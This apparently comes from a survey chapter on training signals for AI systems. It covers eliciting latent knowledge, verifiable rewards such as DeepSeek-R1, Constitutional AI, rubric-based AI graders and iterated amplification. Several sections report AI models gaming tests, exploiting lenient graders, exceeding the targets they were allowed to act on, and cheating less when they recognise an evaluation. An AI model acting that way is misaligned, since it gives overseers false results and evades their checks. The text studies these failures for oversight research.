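| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
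| Theft in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft with a faked picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

The first two situations can't separate the reporters, however many examples the developers collect. The third can, but it favors the wrong one, the human simulator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels come from faked pictures that nobody noticed. The direct translator contradicts all 100 labels and incurs a penalty for each, while the human simulator matches every one. With 100,000 labels of the same quality, the translator would incur 1,000 penalties, so more data of this kind increases the simulator's advantage.

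If the labels contain no mistakes, it isn't clear which reporter training would produce. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the direct translator would be easier to learn, because the system has already worked out what is happening and only has to translate it. But they couldn't rule out the other outcome, and they wanted a method that works in the worst case. Extra cameras would help only until the system found plans that made all of them show a false picture.

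Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both halves of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an agent capable enough to find the highest-reward policy in any version of its environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. Their example is a model that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's accurate labels. It may have learned to recognise correct code, or code that the engineer would approve, and only bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice would reveal which.

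The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training that doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well, but real training may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones. It also covers only methods that rely on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a method that examines the model's internal calculations. It does establish that good labels on easy cases can't guarantee honest answers on hard ones.

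### Whether judging is easier than doing

A common reply is that judges don't need to match the model's ability, because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Leike calls the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation a common theme of scalable oversight. This difference in difficulty also explains why people who couldn't have programmed a backflip could train a simulated robot to do one.

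Research mathematics shows both how well this works and how much effort it takes. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees graded the resulting 39 proofs, with two or three referees per proof. Together, the systems solved seven of the problems, allowing for small errors. The referees often found that a proof treated the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A hurried reader would miss this sort of flaw, though the experiment does not show that training for approval caused it.

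So experts could judge these proofs within days, which may well be quicker than finding them. But a less thorough check can mislead even a specialist team. In February 2026, after an earlier round of the same project, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had at first believed one of its model's proofs was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. Even careful referees don't always give a clear verdict. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic proof checkers from the second round's proofs, leaving out those of one particularly error-prone system. Of the rest, it kept only the proofs that every referee had called essentially flawless or that every referee had said needed major revision, which left 16. The others were not all disputed, since referees could also agree that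 a proof needed only minor repairs.

Wrong proofs take at least as much work to read as right ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the project's third round, in October 2026, in which a wrong proof could receive a negative score while a blank answer received zero. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one, a system would gain by submitting only proofs it thought more likely right than wrong. A rule like this saves the judges time, but it still depends on them to catch the wrong proofs.

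How hard it is to judge a program depends largely on what the judge has to establish. One failed test is enough to reject a program, but a few passed tests can't show that it is correct. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out can be quick, while ruling out every flaw may take longer than writing the program again. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were trying to rule out every flaw with a handful of tests.

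Judging an answer also isn't easier than producing one when the hard part is knowing the subject. The non-experts who took GPQA only had to recognise the right answer among four, as a judge would, and they still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

Training with even a perfectly accurate reward can make a model's work harder for people to judge. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model was trained only to get school mathematics problems right. As training went on, people became worse at judging its solutions. They had just 45 seconds per solution, and more time might have made up for the added difficulty. But the model was not rewarded for being easy to follow, and its solutions seem to have become harder to follow.

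Leike and Bowkis et al. appear to disagree about AI safety research. Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation in this field in particular, so people could train an AI system to do the research by judging its work. Bowkis et al. think that the field has many hard-to-supervise tasks and that approval would be a poor guide to whether the work is correct. Both could be right, because evaluation can be easier than generation and still not be reliable enough for training. For example, a planner will find it easier to choose between two bus networks than to design one, but may still choose the worse network.

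## Replacing human labels with automatic checks and AI graders

When human labels are too expensive or unreliable, a developer can have a machine score the model's attempts. If a program can check the result, the program supplies the reward. Otherwise, another model can grade it. People still decide what counts as a good attempt, but they write the criteria before training starts, and the machine applies them to attempts that nobody reads.

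### Rewards that a program computes

For a mathematics question, a program reads the model's final answer from a specified place in its output and gives a score of 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that compares each attempt with the average of its group, turns these scores into changes to the model. For a group of G attempts at the same problem, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

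$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The adjustment step makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If three attempts succeed instead, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so in both cases the attempt with the unusual result has the most influence on the update.

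An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. Yang and colleagues point out that this network is often about as large as the policy. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average score instead.

As two of Qu's models showed, a group of failures teaches the policy nothing, because every advantage is zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds, so a task that the policy always solves teaches it as little as one that it never solves. If the policy solves a task with probability q on each try, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

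$$1 - q^{G} - (1-q)^{G}$$

At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 28% in a group of 16 attempts and 73% in a group of 64. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task that the model has never solved may be impossible, so one founder would keep it only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

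### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a large demonstration of this method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no human demonstrations of how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to reaching the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

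Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. If experts paid $100 an hour had spent ten minutes scoring each attempt, it would have cost about $89 million.

During training, the model's average score for a single attempt at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although neither behavior was part of the reward.

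The starting score of 15.6% matters because a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time. Training on problems of that difficulty would therefore nearly always have a success to reinforce. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the pretrained model's existing potential, which hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power brought out.

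Guo and colleagues kept the penalty for drifting from the reference policy very weak, with β at 0.001, and reset that reference to the current policy every 400 steps. The model could therefore end up far from where it began, which would risk over-optimisation against a learned reward model. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was hard to read. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added several thousand readable examples, about 800,000 further training examples and more reinforcement learning. The later training included rewards for helpfulness and safety. These are some of the scores before and after:

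| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest GPQA science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval, following precise instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, how often an AI judge prefers the answer | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Checkable rewards had already brought performance in mathematics and science close to or above its final level. They improved instruction following and open-ended writing much less, where no program could determine which answer was better. For these tasks, the team used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

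### Where the correct answers come from

A program that checks answers by comparison needs a correct answer for each question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier and more detailed account of the same work, lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Many of them came from examinations, competitions and public code repositories, so people had already done much of the work of producing them for other reasons.

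The original tests for 7,655 problems from two competition websites were not public, so the team had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated candidate tests. They then filtered the tests using old submissions from human programmers. They discarded any test that a known correct submission failed, and from the rest chose tests that caught known faulty ones.

Matching answers is also a cruder check than it looks, because a correct answer earns the full reward however the model reached it. On a question with four options, random guessing gets about four of 16 attempts right, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before those four guesses. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Testing programs has a similar weakness. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, though some are much better designed than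 others.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker can fill the gap that DeepSeek left. Lean, the best-known one, takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. It can do this however long or unfamiliar the proof is, and no human referee has to follow the argument.

Results from November 2026 show how far automatic proof checking reaches. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with versions for the proof checker Lean. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. A day later, according to Sophie Huiberts (2026) in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known open question about high-dimensional shapes, and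 it also passed Lean's check. In the same month, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. However, a successful check of a finished proof doesn't reveal which signals trained the model that wrote it, so these results aren't evidence about any training method.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a two-line proof. A person still has to check the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

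### How often models game the tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests that cover only some of what they want. Resistance to reward hacking was the quality that Barber and Denain's interviewees most often demanded of a training task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or look for the fix in later versions of the code. One founder said that closing off such shortcuts takes many rounds of revision.

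One way to measure the habit is to set impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates from spring 2026. (A system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a model.)

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
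| Coding | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | None against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

A model can pass these tasks only by cheating, so the rates probably overstate how often either model cheats on ordinary work. The newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction, which did not help Opus 4.6 on the screen-and-mouse tasks.

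Later models have done better still. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. In 48% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the target it had permission to act on. GPT-6 Astra never did. These results measure a broader kind of overreach than gaming a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

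An outside test supports that caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This comparison is tentative because it covers one task and the work took only a couple of days.

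Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that awareness of being tested affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, signs inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models cheat less when they recognise a test, as Fable 5.2 did, the cheating rates measured in recognisable tests will be too low. The fall in cheating since the spring looks real, but its size is uncertain.

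### Constitutional AI

Where no program can check the result, a model can make the judgement that a person would have made. This is AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would avoid harmful answers without having people label harmful answers, and they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", to guide the judgements. The method first produces better examples to imitate:

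1. A model that is already helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model receives its own answer together with a principle from the list and writes a critique of the answer.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the critique. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. A pretrained model trains to imitate the rewritten answers.

Reinforcement learning follows:

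5. The model from step 4 writes two answers to each prompt.
6. A judge model reads both answers and a principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
7. Developers train a reward model on these probabilities and then train the policy against it, as in RLHF.

In step 6, suppose the judge gives the first answer 80% and the second 20%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model fits this label best when it scores the first answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the second. The label therefore also records how confident the judge was, which a person's simple choice does not.

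The AI judge replaced people only for comparisons about harm. The reward model's training data still included about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, alongside about 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness. The process started from a helpful model that had been trained with human feedback. The researchers wrote 16 principles, and people wrote many of the prompts. The judge also learned the meaning of words like "harmful" from human text.

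### How AI labels compare with human ones

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained with AI labels to models trained with human labels. In summarising Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with AI labels to one trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and preferred the model trained with human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time. In a test of giving harmless answers in conversation, people rated 88% of the answers as harmless when the model was trained with AI labels, and 76% when it was trained with human labels.

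More recently, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. The models' agreement with human graders scored between 79.4 and 81.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Human graders agree with each other about as well on similar tasks.

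Those are expensive models, and training needs millions of verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore checked how closely cheaper graders matched the majority of the three:

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% |

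The last grader is wrong about 38% of the medical criteria, and nearly all of its mistakes are too generous. A policy can exploit these mistakes because they reward it for things it hasn't done.

Developers still use weaker graders because they are cheaper. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If a grader reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each verdict, a million verdicts cost about $750 from GPT-4o-mini and $16,500 from Sonnet. A million ten-minute verdicts from experts would cost $16.7 million.

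AI graders are cheap enough that a developer can ask the same model many times, but this only averages out its random errors. When Guo and colleagues built the reward model for helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times in random order. Changing the order turns any preference for whichever answer came first into random error, which averaging reduces. Averaging would not remove a preference for long answers, so they also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. They could correct these two biases because they already knew about them.

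Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would share their systematic errors, such as the preference of ChatGPT's users for agreeable answers.

### Rubrics as rewards

Instead of asking a judge which answer is better overall, a developer can ask it to check an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The grader decides whether each criterion holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and the reward is

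$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms. Recommending a prescription drug has a weight of −2, which means an answer earns 2 points for not doing it. An answer that tells them to call an ambulance, asks nothing and recommends no drug scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A blank answer would score 0.2 because it recommends no drug.

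A rubric makes the grading standard visible, so a doctor can read it and object to the weight given to a criterion. It also breaks grading into narrower questions, which should be easier to answer consistently. But the total score is still a proxy for quality, and training can exploit either the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions.

### When the grader is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to distinguish these two failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on science questions, each time with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The three frontier models served as a reference panel and were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied and calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

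| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak grader's medical run, about two-thirds of the apparent new gains were false. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation counts a credit as false only when the whole panel agrees that it is. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader improved until training ended.

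The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of these cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug without the dose the rubric required. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point.

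Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the grader's own scores rose almost to the end. A developer could use this signal to stop training in time without running the panel.

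### When the rubric is incomplete

A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with answers from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

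The judges without a rubric were also models, and they may have penalized the extra length more than a patient would, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they describe the link between the rubric's balance and the longer answers as a correlation. The result also shows a weakness in HealthBench, because that benchmark uses rubrics too and recorded steady improvement for the same model.

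Rubrics written by models can also contain outright mistakes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric by one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

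Across 150 such questions, an attacking model got a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one 8% of the time with the best rubric writer and 26% with the worst. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest rate was 36%. Rubrics based on a carefully checked statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on those 45. The exact rates are not very reliable, because changing only the checker that judged whether answers were dishonest moved one model's rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker also saw the rubric, whereas a model in training usually has to find the rubric's flaws by trial and error.

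### Slowing the exploitation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models learn to exploit a grader's flaws by planting flaws in one. They added 0.5 to the reward when an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two settings, the feature was probably too rare for the model to come across.

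In the health setting, rewarding the model for praising itself lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without this planted flaw raised it to 47.4. A grader's small, irrelevant preference can therefore lower a score by more than training without that preference would raise it.

Rubric Dropout aims to make flaws in a rubric less rewarding to exploit. At each training step, it removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before computing the reward. The same remaining criteria apply to every attempt in a group, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list to look "well-organized", no longer earns points every time.

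In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded the training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a more reliable check on separate questions. These are Sonnet's scores for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

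Late in training, scores were about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science with dropout than without it. Dropout hardly changed the best score in medicine, and the science score still fell by more than 12 points from its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a science score of 67.5, well above the late score with dropout. Dropout mainly limits the damage from training too long, so it seems most useful alongside a way to tell when to stop.

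Dropping criteria independently also leaves a loophole when several are nearly the same. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%, and *Rubric Dropout* reports a further improvement from it. None of these changes adds a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

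### What people still have to judge

Each of these methods removes the need for a person to judge every attempt, and each gives people something else to get right.

| Method | Human work it removes | Human work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | Marking solutions | Supplying correct answers |
| Running tests | Reviewing each program | Writing tests and closing off shortcuts |
| Proof checking | Refereeing each proof | Checking the formal statement |
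| Constitutional AI | Comparing answers for harm | Writing principles, and comparing answers for helpfulness |
| Rubrics | Grading each answer | Choosing criteria and weights |

People also have to audit the results. Yang, Fu and colleagues' survey lists objectives, initial data, tools, safety constraints and independent audits among the places where human intentions can still enter, even when nobody evaluates individual attempts. Models can draft much of this material, as they did with the tests for DeepSeek and the rubrics for *ImpossibleRubrics*, but in both cases the developers had to check the drafts against something more reliable. DeepSeek's developers used human-written programs known to be right or wrong. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin and colleagues had one author inspect all 169 statements of what the evidence allowed.

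Writing a test or rubric takes much less work than judging millions of attempts, so a developer can spend a day of an expert's time on a single rubric. But a mistake in a test or rubric also does more harm. A wrong label misleads training about one attempt or one pair, while a faulty test can mislead training 320 times if the developer uses the task for 320 attempts. A flaw in a generic criterion such as "well-organized" may affect thousands of prompts.

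A person comparing two answers can object to a fault that nobody anticipated, whereas a rubric penalises only the faults that its author listed or that a broad criterion happens to cover. For example, a transport planner could easily write a criterion for short waits, but could hardly list every way 16 bus routes might work badly together.

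## Breaking a task into pieces that people can judge

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds a training signal for a large task from many small judgements. For example, a planner who may be unable to judge a whole bus network can still judge whether one particular change of buses takes too long.

The method depends on two assumptions, which OpenAI set out when it announced the work. A person who can't do or judge the whole task must be able to split any piece of it into smaller pieces, and to do the smallest pieces unaided. In OpenAI's example, a person could split the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. More splitting eventually leads to questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

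### How iterated amplification works

Call the person H and the model in training X. To produce one training example:

1. H reads a question Q and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question.
3. H repeats this a fixed number of times, and can use each answer to choose the next question.
4. H combines what the copies said into an answer, A.
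5. X trains to give the answer A when it receives Q directly, with no splitting.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and the copies of X. If training happened in separate rounds, each new model would try to match the team that the previous model belonged to:

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$$

At the start, X answers at random, so the team can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then rely on X for them and answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. If every question split into three and the splitting went ten levels deep, a person working without a model would have to answer 3^10, or 59,049, small questions for each large one, while a person working with X handles only one level.

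The cycle resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with H in place of the search program, but it has no outside score like the result of a game. Only H's choices about how to split questions and combine the results define a good answer, so any value judgements have to come from those choices.

H could not do this for every question in a long training run. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, H′, to imitate the person, and run four processes at the same time:

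1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every smaller question and every final answer.
2. H′ trains to predict H's decisions from these records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from process 3.

H′ needs relatively few examples because it only has to learn how to split a task and combine the answers, not how to do the whole task. But the answers H has to work with change as X improves, so H must supply new examples throughout training to keep H′ up to date.

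### The 13th power of a permutation

One of the test tasks in the 2018 paper concerns permutations. A permutation σ of 64 items sends each item to one of the 64, and never sends two items to the same place. The model sees σ and has to say where an item x ends up after k applications, written σ^k(x). These two rules split the question:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)\Big)$$

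Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H asks X where x goes after six applications, asks where that item goes after another six, and looks up the last application. Six applications can be split into two sets of three, and H can look up three applications without X.

In a very simple permutation, eight people sit in a circle and everyone moves one seat along. Six moves take the person in seat 1 to seat 7, six more take them to seat 5, and one more takes them to seat 6, the same seat they would reach after 13 single moves. The permutations in the experiment were random, so X could not use a shortcut like counting seats.

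X learns the second and third powers first, because H can already do them alone. That lets the team compute powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. A fully trained X gives the result directly, without going through these stages, and may have found a quite different way to compute it.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five such tasks and counted how often training had to consult H:

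| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | 24,000 |
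| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this item? | 20,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn these tasks. Iterated amplification learned them almost as quickly without any, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer took between three and ten calls to each model. Training then used each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them.

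H was a hand-coded program rather than a person. It split every question correctly, and a look-up always returned the right fact. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own answers to smaller questions without training going wrong, which was not obvious beforehand. As Christiano and colleagues say, it gives no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

### Summaries of whole books

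Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a test with people and real text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. For context, each task also included summaries of earlier parts.

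Labellers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, as in ordinary RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that task, so they didn't have to read the books. Near the top of the tree, that text was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each data point from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much.

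For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues expect more trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may turn out to matter 200 pages later, and with feelings that build up through hints too slight for a chapter summary to include.

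The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the model's work no longer needs to be split, but a labeller still doesn't have time to read the novel before judging the summary.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

The research organisation Ought studied the same idea, which it called factored cognition, without machine learning. It wanted to know when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part of the problem. Ought (2020) reported an experiment on claims about film reviews, such as a claim that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

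One person read a whole review, wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for it from supporting claims and short quotations. Another person who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

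Without evidence, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With supporting claims and quotations, the group classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The result is encouraging but fragile. Ought chose the rule for pooling the judges' estimates after seeing the data, other rules lowered the accuracy to between 55% and 67%, and judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

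The errors resemble those in the book summaries. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. In eight cases, the judges didn't notice that the argument lacked a key piece of evidence. The person attacking the argument had no good way to warn them, because it is hard to show with a quotation that something is missing.

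Some problems contain pieces that can be solved separately. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which people worked on problems in ten-minute turns. One problem required a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

### Grading a solution step by step

Mathematical solutions are already divided into steps, and a grader can read each step in the context of those before it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution as right or wrong, while process supervision labels each step and so also shows where a solution went wrong.

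People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution is the probability that every step is right:

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

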